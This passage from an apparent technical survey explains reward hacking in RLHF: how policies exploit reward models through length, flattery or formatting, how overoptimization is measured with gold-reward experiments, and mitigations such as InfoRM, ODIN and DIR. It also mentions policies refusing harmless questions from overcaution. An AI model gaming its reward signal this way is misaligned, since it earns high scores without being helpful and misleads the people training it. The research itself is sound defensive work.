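# Reward models that resist reward hacking through information constraints, compared with ensembles and KL penalties

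## How does a policy come to exploit its reward model, and how is that measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect people's choices between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Its scores serve as the reward for the language model in training, which is called the policy. The scores only estimate what people want, so a policy that trains against them for long enough tends to find answers that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking and have tried to prevent it by restricting the reward model, combining several reward models, or keeping the policy close to its starting point.

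### Training in three steps

The standard method comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which applied it to GPT-3. First, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts, producing the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Next, contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. In the last step, the policy, which started as the SFT model, answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the last step uses no human labels, so nothing in it corrects the reward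 model when it gives a bad answer a high score.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. With $r_c$ for the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ for that of the rejected one, the probability and the training loss are

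$$P = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.18, the loss rises to 1.70, and training corrects the scores about four and a half times as strongly. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability or the loss. The loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, though more and more slowly, so it sets no upper limit on an answer's score.

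Several methods can optimise a policy against the finished reward model. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the weights in many small steps, making answers more likely if they scored better than expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so it doesn't need a separate network to estimate the expected score.

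### Why the labels leave the reward open

A preference label records which answer won, but not why. If every winning answer in a dataset is both more accurate and longer than its rival, a reward model that scores accuracy fits the labels perfectly, but so does one that counts words, and so do many mixtures of the two. The loss cannot distinguish between these models, and more pairs of the same kind would not help. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat this ambiguity, which can persist even when data are plentiful, as a primary cause of reward hacking. Reward models end up relying on spurious features, which correlate with the labels but are not what makes an answer better.

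Real datasets are much less lopsided than the imaginary one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer was labelled as better in three of them. It was 55.7% of the time in WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), 59.6% in Stack (upvotes on technical questions) and 63.1% in RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences).

The strength of that signal can be quantified as mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the two answers appear in random order, which one won is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, or one bit. If the longer answer always won, knowing which was longer would remove all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between length and label would be one bit. It would be zero if length were irrelevant. At 63.1% agreement, about 0.95 bits of uncertainty remain,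 so length provides roughly 0.05 bits per label. On WebGPT it provides less than 0.01.

The reward models still relied on length. When Singhal and colleagues scored sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.67 on RLCD, 0.55 on Stack and 0.72 on WebGPT. WebGPT had the highest correlation even though its labels were the least related to length. They explain this by how the model learned during training. It stayed unsure about most pairs, and the few on which it became confident were largely pairs where the longer answer was preferred. When it was confidently wrong, it was usually because it had favored the longer answer.

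PPO then made the most of this. On WebGPT the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into narrow bands of length and asked how much the reward had risen within each band. On WebGPT only 2% of the gain came from there, against 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from moving to longer answers. They also replaced the learned reward with one that paid for nothing except approaching a target length:

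| Dataset | Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

The judges here were language models used in place of people, and they may be biased towards longer answers. That bias can't be the whole explanation, since choosing the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Still, it is hard to believe that a learned reward captured much about quality when a reward based only on length does as well.

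These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and developers have since worked on the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a major public ranking. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (around 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (around 480). A reward model without length bias should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. All five models failed this test. An older model showed the usual bias towards padded answers, while several newer ones scored them lower, so a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues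 think this overcorrected.

Besides length, which is the easiest such feature to count, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) covers list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). It reports that the choices of the models it tested conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. These features can also carry some information about quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, notes that people often prefer detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for long answers. The ideal correlation between length and reward may therefore not be zero. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated spurious features at once, each of which carries some signal about quality.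 It also cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues, who saw answers grow longer under GRPO when the reward came from a written checklist rather than a preference-trained reward model. Items that reward the presence of something made up 90.2% of the checklist's weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them.

A reward model that relies on such features can still do well in testing, because developers usually test it on held-out pairs that resemble its training data, where length and quality are still correlated. The responses in these pairs make up the audit distribution. Reinforcement learning then produces new responses, the policy-induced distribution, which shifts with every update and may not be represented in the reward model's training data. In the OpenAI work, most of the comparison data came from supervised models and only some from policies already trained by PPO. Once the policy starts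 writing long answers with little content, length no longer indicates quality, but the reward model still scores longer answers higher.

Lambert distinguishes exploiting a reward model from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. A policy that exploits its reward model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but a higher proxy reward no longer means better performance on the actual goal.

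### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring how a policy exploits its reward model requires knowing the true quality of its answers at many points in training, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used OpenAI's existing 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer without further human labelling, they could plot the proxy and gold rewards throughout training.

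They plotted them against how far the policy had moved from the SFT model. The usual measure of that is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each answer $y$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one short and one long. The SFT model gives each half the time, and the trained policy gives the long one 90% of the time. The policy's KL divergence from the SFT model is then $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If the SFT model had given the long answer only 1% of the time, the same policy's divergence would be 3.8 nats. Answers that the policy now favours and the SFT model almost never gave add the most to the divergence. For best-of-n,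 the formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

In the typical curve both rewards rise at first. Then the gold reward flattens and turns down while the proxy reward keeps climbing. This is overoptimization, the measurable form of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with two short formulas, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the SFT model's reward counts as zero:

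$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it declines, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the SFT model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and held when tested at n = 60,000.

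Bigger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked or the gap between proxy and gold reward. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a given number of nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods, and comparing their curves at equal KL divergence can be misleading.

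Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to answers outside the proxy's training distribution, where patterns that used to hold no longer do. They give answer length as an example, and mention having seen policies in related experiments write very long answers where short ones would have been better. They also show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus well-behaved random noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on selecting lucky noise, so gold reward would lag behind the proxy but still rise.

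The gold model is a reward model trained on human labels, so the method can't detect any gap between those labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation. They also warn that reward models tend to correlate with one another, which matters because an exploit that raises both the proxy and gold scores would look like progress.

Even so, the gold-model test has become standard. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt it from openly available parts, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model of 7 billion. In one version, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate. Miao and colleagues used nearly the same design, including the label noise, to test InfoRM. The shapes of the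 resulting curves can be compared across papers, but their heights can be compared only if the gold model and its scaling are the same.

### Where one can intervene

Developers can intervene at four points between the labels and the policy's exploitation of the reward model. They can restrict what the reward model represents. If the internal vector behind its score contains no information about length, for example, the score cannot reward length. They can also cap the reward, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves unbounded, or combine several reward models, which may not all make the same mistake about the same answer. Finally, they can limit how far the policy moves from the SFT model, usually with a KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from that model. On Gao and colleagues' plot, this limit stops the policy partway along the curve, while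 the other three interventions are meant to change the curve's shape.

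## How does an information bottleneck limit what a reward model can represent?

A standard reward model computes its score from the language model's last internal state, a vector of several thousand numbers. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model to use anything in that vector that helps predict the labels, and doesn't penalise it for keeping the rest. An information bottleneck adds a penalty for the information the model keeps. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the idea in 2000, and Alemi and colleagues turned it into a training method for neural networks in 2016. Miao and colleagues applied it to reward models in 2024 under the name InfoRM. In a longer 2025 paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues tested it on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

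### The objective

Let $X$ stand for a prompt with its two answers, $Y$ for the label (which answer won), and $S$ for the latent representation, the vector from which the model computes its scores. InfoRM's objective is

$$\max \; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

The preference term, $I(S;Y)$, is the mutual information between the representation and the label, so it is high when the representation predicts the label well. The bottleneck term, $I(X;S \mid Y)$, is the information the representation carries about the answers once the label is known. This can include their topic, wording, layout and length. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the bottleneck term is penalized. At $\beta = 0.1$, keeping one extra nat of such information is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.1 nats about the label.

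Neither term is practical to calculate. The preference term requires the true probability of each label given a representation, which nobody knows. The bottleneck term requires comparing the representation of one pair of answers with those of every pair that could occur, and there are far too many possible texts. Miao and colleagues therefore maximise a variational lower bound, which replaces the unknown distributions with ones they can calculate and never exceeds the true objective.

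The derivation starts by replacing $I(X;S \mid Y)$ with $I(X;S)$, which is all the information the representation keeps about the answers. Since the model computes $S$ from $X$ without seeing $Y$,

$$I(X;S) = I(S;Y) + I(X;S \mid Y)$$

so $I(X;S)$ is at least as large as the term it replaces, and subtracting it gives a lower bound. This has a side effect. In the original objective, information about the label was free. Now it costs $\beta$ like everything else, so at $\beta = 0.1$ each nat about the label is worth only 0.9.

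To estimate the preference term, InfoRM uses a decoder, a small network that gives a probability $q(y \mid s)$ for the label given the representation. For any decoder,

$$I(S;Y) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \mid s)\right]$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the answers. Nothing in the reward model affects $H(Y)$, so training can ignore it and simply raise the average log-probability of the correct label. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, this is ordinary reward model training.

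What remains is $I(X;S)$, which depends on $p(s)$, the distribution of representations over all inputs. Miao and colleagues put a fixed distribution $p_0(s)$ in its place, the standard normal, which has mean zero and variance one in every coordinate:

$$I(X;S) \le \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x) \,\|\, p_0(s)\big)\right]$$

The right-hand side overstates the information by the KL divergence of $p(s)$ from $p_0(s)$. The model can reduce this excess by making the overall distribution of its representations closer to a standard normal.

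### Encoder, noise and decoder

InfoRM's encoder is a language model with a linear output layer that produces $2K$ numbers for each answer: $K$ means $\mu$ and $K$ noise scales $\sigma$. In training, the model draws $K$ random values $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and computes the representation as

$$s = \mu + \sigma \epsilon$$

A small network $g$, the decoder, then turns $s$ into a score. The noise limits how much information $s$ can carry because it makes nearby values hard to tell apart. Without noise, a real number could in principle store any amount of detail in its decimal places. Drawing $\epsilon$ separately and then scaling it (the reparameterization trick) lets training adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by ordinary gradient descent.

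With subscript $c$ for the chosen answer and $r$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma_{\text{logistic}}\big(g(s_c) - g(s_r)\big) + \beta\left(D_c + D_r\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{logistic}}$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and $D_c$ and $D_r$ are the KL divergences of the two answers' latent distributions from the standard normal. These divergences are separate from the KL penalty on the policy.

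### What information costs

In one dimension, the charge for an answer before multiplying by $\beta$ is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

| Mean $\mu$ | Noise scale $\sigma$ | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.32 |

If every answer has $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the coordinate uses zero nats and carries no information about the answer, because its value is pure noise whatever the answer. Moving the mean away from zero makes an answer distinguishable from others, and reducing the noise makes its position more precise, but both use nats. The total is the sum over all $K$ coordinates, and a coordinate that the model leaves unused adds nothing to it.

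Suppose the model places a chosen answer at $\mu = 1$ and a rejected one at $\mu = -1$, both with $\sigma = 0.5$. Encoding the pair takes 1.64 nats, which adds 0.16 to the loss at $\beta = 0.1$. If the decoder outputs $s$ as the score, the preference loss averages about 0.15, for a total of about 0.32. A model that stored nothing would have to guess, and its loss would be 0.69, so storing the information lowers the total loss. At $\beta = 1$, the same representation would have a total loss of 1.79, which is worse than storing nothing. Once $\beta$ reaches 1, no stored information can lower the total loss, because the representation can't contain more information about the label than it contains about the answers.

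The same comparison limits how much information is worth storing at any $\beta$. Perfect prediction can lower the loss by at most 0.69, so an encoder that stores more than $0.69/\beta$ nats per pair on average does worse than one that stores nothing. The limit is about 7 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, 69 at 0.01 and 690 at 0.001. Real labels are too noisy to predict perfectly, so the useful amount is lower still. As $\beta$ rises, training pushes the means towards zero and the noise scales towards one, and the encoder stops using coordinates that contribute little to predicting the label.

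All of this applies only to the answers in the preference data. After the reward model is trained, a policy can write an answer that the encoder maps to a mean far outside the usual range, and the decoder will still score it. Miao and colleagues use these outlying representations as a warning sign of reward hacking.

### Does compression remove spurious features?

Miao and colleagues present the bottleneck as a way to filter out spurious features, with length as their main example. They argue that people may value detail but not length as such. In 2024 they measured the average length of answers on about a dozen datasets during policy training. Policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained against a standard reward model. They found the same in 2025 with Llama2-7B on two datasets. They also give examples in which the policy trained against InfoRM answers harmless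 questions that other policies refuse out of excessive caution.

The length measurements are encouraging, but they come from the policy's answers and don't show what the representation contains. Answers might also stay shorter because the policy changed less overall. The general claim is open to doubt because the objective defines relevance entirely by the labels. If the longer answer wins 65% of the time, length provides about 0.07 bits per label, which the objective treats as information about human preference.

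The best possible representation of a pair of answers contains no information beyond the probability that each one wins. Anything else would add nats without improving the prediction. So compression removes information about length if length makes no difference to that probability once the model has taken everything else into account. Otherwise, there is no reason for compression to remove it.

Suppose a feature measures quality and agrees with the label 90% of the time. If judges respond only to quality, and the better answer happens to be longer in 69% of pairs, then length agrees with the label 65% of the time. But length adds no information about the label once quality is known, so a good compressor drops it. Now suppose judges also like long answers for their own sake, so that length and quality each provide independent evidence about the label. Length still agrees with the label 65%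 of the time, but it adds about 0.02 bits to what quality provides, so the best representation reflects it.

The first case also requires the model to recognise quality well. If the model misses some factual errors, length can still improve its predictions, because length is correlated with the quality it failed to detect. Compression therefore helps least where the reward model is worst at recognising quality.

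A high enough $\beta$ can remove a feature that predicts the label. If length were the only useful feature and agreed with the label in a share $p$ of pairs, storing one nat about which answer is longer would provide at most $(2p-1)^2$ nats about the label. Length is worth storing only if that gain exceeds $\beta$, which requires $p$ above about 66% at $\beta = 0.1$ and above 55% at $\beta = 0.01$. In all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, $p$ falls between those thresholds, so this simple model would drop length at $\beta = 0.1$ and keep it at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would also drop a genuine sign of quality that was no more reliable than length. When several features predict the label, the encoder can combine them into a single estimate of how good an answer is, so length doesn't have to be worth storing as a separate coordinate.

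Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They argue that general compression can't guarantee the removal of a bias because InfoRM's objective doesn't refer to the biased feature. Their method, DIR, penalises information about a biased feature specified in advance.

They also tested InfoRM on a spurious feature whose relation to the labels they controlled. Starting from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, they added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the start of one answer in some of the pairs, and varied how often it went to the preferred answer. They trained reward models on the result and measured their accuracy twice, once on unaltered pairs and once with the sentence added to the worse answer in each pair. With 80% of the training pairs altered, the results were:

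| How often the sentence went to the preferred answer | Standard model, unaltered | Standard model, sentence added | InfoRM, unaltered | InfoRM, sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 86.4% | 84.0% |

At 50%, the sentence carried no information about the label. At 70%, it carried about 0.12 bits per altered pair, and a model that had learned to reward it would overrate a worse answer that contained it. The standard model lost 6.7 points in that condition, and InfoRM lost 2.4. At 30%, the sentence usually marked the rejected answer, so a model that relied on it did better when the worse answer contained it. The standard model gained 8.4 points, and InfoRM gained 2.4.

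So compression reduced the sentence's influence by roughly two thirds, more than one would expect from the argument about ideal representations. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had little reason to make InfoRM look good. It is harder to tell whether any influence remained. InfoRM also lost 2.4 points when only 20% of pairs were altered and the sentence was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so a change of that size could be noise.

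### Accuracy inside and outside the training distribution

Another way to test the bottleneck is to see whether InfoRM picks the better answer more often on data unlike its training set. In 2025, Miao and colleagues trained standard and InfoRM reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which record people's choices between an AI assistant's answers. They tested both on held-out pairs from the same data and on four other benchmarks. RewardBench covers several kinds of task, RM-Bench concentrates on subtle errors and differences of style, TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and HelpSteer contains answers that people rated for helpfulness. Each cell gives the standard model's accuracy followed by InfoRM's, in per cent:

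| Language model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | HelpSteer | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9 → 68.7 | 62.1 → 63.3 | 40.6 → 46.9 | 57.6 → 60.2 | 73.6 → 73.7 | 72.3 → 72.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9 → 71.2 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 59.8 → 62.7 | 73.4 → 73.6 | 70.3 → 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 → 72.1 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 60.3 → 61.1 | 73.7 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 73.4 |
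| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 66.2 | 53.9 → 54.5 | 59.7 → 62.3 | 74.7 → 74.4 | 73.6 → 73.2 |

On the Anthropic data, the two kinds of model are within half a point of each other in seven of eight comparisons. The exception is Llama3-8B on harmlessness, where InfoRM is 2.4 points better. On the other four benchmarks, InfoRM is ahead in all sixteen comparisons, by between 0.4 and 6.2 points. The table has no error bars and some of the differences are tiny, but chance is unlikely to explain why InfoRM is ahead in all sixteen.

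However, the gains are uneven, averaging more than two points on RewardBench, TruthfulQA and HelpSteer but only 0.7 on RM-Bench. RM-Bench is the benchmark that tests for superficial features, so one would expect especially large gains there if ignoring those features were InfoRM's main advantage. The gains on RewardBench and TruthfulQA were also smallest for Qwen2.5-7B, whose standard reward model already had the highest scores.

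Miao and colleagues cite a theoretical bound as a reason to expect better generalization. It limits the difference between a model's loss on its training examples and its expected loss on new ones, and it shrinks as the representation keeps less information about the input. But the bound applies only to new examples from the same distribution as the training data, where InfoRM shows no consistent advantage. It doesn't cover the benchmarks on which InfoRM did better, or the answers of a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model.

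The benchmarks don't cover those answers either, since all six consist of fixed answers and belong to the audit distribution.

### Size, unfamiliar prompts and settings

The 2024 paper came closer to testing InfoRM on a policy's own answers, using the gold-reward design with noisy labels. Miao and colleagues trained proxies of 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and compared the gold reward at the end of reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger proxies help. In the InfoRM experiments, adding the bottleneck helped more than enlarging a standard reward model. InfoRM also improved with size, so the two methods can be combined. The bottleneck adds only a small output layer and decoder, so it needs much less compute than a larger model.

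InfoRM was also less sensitive to a change in the prompts used for reinforcement learning. The proxies had learned from answers to prompts in AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. When the policy instead trained on prompts from Flan, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions, its final gold reward dropped sharply with a standard reward model but stayed fairly stable with InfoRM. The policy had only 1.4 billion parameters, and neither InfoRM paper reports results for language models above 8 billion. The 2024 paper lists larger models as an open question.

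InfoRM has two main settings, the penalty weight $\beta$ and the size $K$ of the latent representation. In 2024, Miao and colleagues tried $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and $K$ at 32, 64 and 128. They trained policies against these reward models, and GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to the harmlessness prompts with the answers from before reinforcement learning. The win rate was highest at $\beta = 0.1$ and $K = 128$. Both were the largest values tried, so the search couldn't show whether larger ones would be better.

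The 2025 paper partly fills that gap. Its reward models used sizes of 128 or 256. A test on Llama2-7B with the helpfulness data included stronger compression, and the win rate again peaked at $\beta = 0.1$. Miao and colleagues also tracked how many of the policy's answers had outlying representations. That share rose sharply late in training when $\beta$ was below 0.1 and stayed low otherwise. They take this as evidence that weaker compression lets irrelevant information through, and they recommend 0.1 because a higher $\beta$ risks also removing useful information.

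The bottleneck's size should matter less than $\beta$ once it has enough coordinates, because unused coordinates add nothing to the compression penalty. The best $\beta$ probably varies between datasets. In both years, Miao and colleagues tuned it on reward models trained with the Anthropic data, where even the better models agree with the human label only about three-quarters of the time. With cleaner labels, each nat of stored information would be more useful for prediction, so the same $\beta$ would compress less.

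## Can a reward model be trained to ignore length, flattery or formatting?

An information bottleneck penalises all the information a reward model stores at the same rate. Developers who already know that their reward model overrates a particular feature, such as length, can instead penalise the model for using that feature. They need to measure the feature in every training answer, which is easy for length, fairly easy for bold type or lists, and hard for flattery. They also need to measure how much the reward model depends on the feature, and the main methods differ in how they do this.

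### Two heads and a correlation penalty

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave their reward model two output layers, or heads, on top of one shared language model. One head produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of the two scores, so together they have to predict the labels. Training also minimises a length term:

$$\left|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\right| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

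Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with length. A further penalty pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy both penalties, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights. They discard the length head before reinforcement learning and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

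The reward model was trained on about 22,000 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-rated conversations. The rank correlation between its scores and answer length fell from 0.42 to about zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, although raters had preferred the longer answer in 66% of those pairs.

The policies improved too. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers with the SFT model's. Because GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, they compared only policies whose answers had similar average lengths. Above 210 tokens, the best ODIN policies beat the best ones trained against a standard reward model, even when the standard training included a length penalty, a limit on the reward and more tuning. This held for both PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. Eight students also compared answers from policies matched for length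 and preferred ODIN's at all three lengths tested.

However, ODIN still favoured the longer answer. When human raters preferred the longer answer, the standard model was right 86.8% of the time and ODIN 82.4%. When they preferred the shorter one, the figures were 39.3% and 45.4%. These figures imply that ODIN picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the standard model and 66% for the human raters. The penalty could miss this because Chen and colleagues compute the correlation separately over the chosen and the rejected answers in a batch, which compares answers to different prompts but never the lengths of two answers to the same prompt.

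Pearson correlation also misses any relation that isn't roughly a straight line. Suppose answers come in three equally common lengths, and the reward model scores them by length alone:

| Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 |
| 300 | 0 |

The correlation is zero because the score's rise from 100 to 200 tokens cancels its fall from 200 to 300. But length completely determines the score, so their mutual information is 0.92 bits, the full entropy of the score. A policy that writes 100-token answers could gain a full point by doubling their length without improving them. The rank correlation is also zero, since it detects only relations that mostly rise or mostly fall. ODIN's near-zero rank correlation therefore rules out a steady trend with length across answers, but not a score that peaks at a particular length.

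### Penalising information about a named feature

Li and colleagues designed DIR to remove dependence of any shape by replacing the correlation with mutual information. Let $X$ be a prompt with its two answers, $\hat{Y}$ the reward model's prediction of which answer wins, and $B$ the biased feature. The objective is

$$\max \; I(\hat{Y};X) - \lambda\, I(\hat{Y};B)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of information about $B$. As with InfoRM, training replaces each term with a bound that can be calculated.

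Li and colleagues use the Barber-Agakov lower bound for the preference term, as InfoRM does for its decoder, so this half of DIR is ordinary reward model training.

The bias term needs an upper bound, because pushing down a lower bound could leave the true value high. Li and colleagues start from the data-processing inequality: a calculation can't produce information about $B$ that its input didn't contain. The reward model computes its prediction from the hidden states $H$ of the two answers, so

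$$I(\hat{Y};B) \le I(H;B)$$

If the hidden states contain no information about length, the scores can't depend on it. But DIR also penalises the model when the hidden states contain information about length that the scores don't use, so it may remove more information than it needs to.

To bound $I(H;B)$, Li and colleagues use the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, which Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, introduced as a general method for reducing mutual information. A small network, the bias predictor, tries to read the feature from the hidden states and gives a probability $q(b \mid h)$ for each possible value. The estimate is

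$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\left[\log q(b \mid h)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[\log q(b \mid h)\right]$$

The matched average uses each pair's own value of the feature, and the shuffled average uses values from other pairs in the batch. If the predictor gives higher probabilities to the matched values, the hidden states contain information about the feature. Suppose the feature has two equally common values, and the predictor always gives one of them a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time. The matched average is −0.33 and the shuffled average is −1.20, so the estimate is 0.88 nats. If those probabilities are the best possible, the true mutual information is 0.37 nats, which is below the estimate.

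Cheng and colleagues prove the bound for the true probabilities but point out that it can fail when a trained network replaces them. It still holds if the network's predictions are closer to the real relation between $H$ and $B$ than to no relation. Otherwise, the error is smaller than the network's KL divergence from the true probabilities. In the worst case, a predictor that always outputs 50% makes the two averages equal, so the estimate is zero however much the hidden states reveal. Li and colleagues present the bound as valid for any predictor, though their proof covers only the true probabilities.

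For this reason, DIR alternates between training the predictor and the reward model. On each batch, the predictor first takes one or more steps to predict the feature more accurately. The reward model then takes a step to lower both its preference loss and the estimated information about the feature. The predictor's learning rate starts 500 times higher than the reward model's, which helps it adapt as the hidden states change. But the predictor is only a two-layer classifier, so when it fails to find a feature, the information may still be present in a form that such a small network can't detect.

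Predicting an exact token count from the hidden states would be difficult, so Li and colleagues train the predictor to classify whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. Its input is the chosen answer's hidden state minus the rejected one's. Compared with giving the predictor both hidden states in full, this raised accuracy on one of RewardBench's harder categories from 78.9% to 83.6% but lowered accuracy on safety by 1.2 points.

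This choice also changes what DIR requires of the reward model. If the differences give the predictor no information about which answer was longer, they have the same distribution whether the longer or the shorter answer won, so the reward model is equally accurate on both kinds of pair. It may still score long answers higher on average if they win more often for other reasons.

### What DIR did to length

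Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, in which the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones. The standard reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on RM-Bench. DIR reduced this to 0.468, the lowest of the methods they tested, but most of the correlation remained. Such correlations seem hard to eliminate. Fein and colleagues measured rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in reward models trained to have no length bias.

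The effect on policies was larger than this modest change suggests. Li and colleagues ran PPO on 20,000 prompts, starting from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and from a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The results below are for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The first column of scores is the average over nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. MT-Bench gives the win rate over the starting model in conversations, and AlpacaEval gives the win rate over a version of GPT-4, before and after a statistical correction for length.

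| Reward model | Nine benchmarks | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8% | – | – | – |
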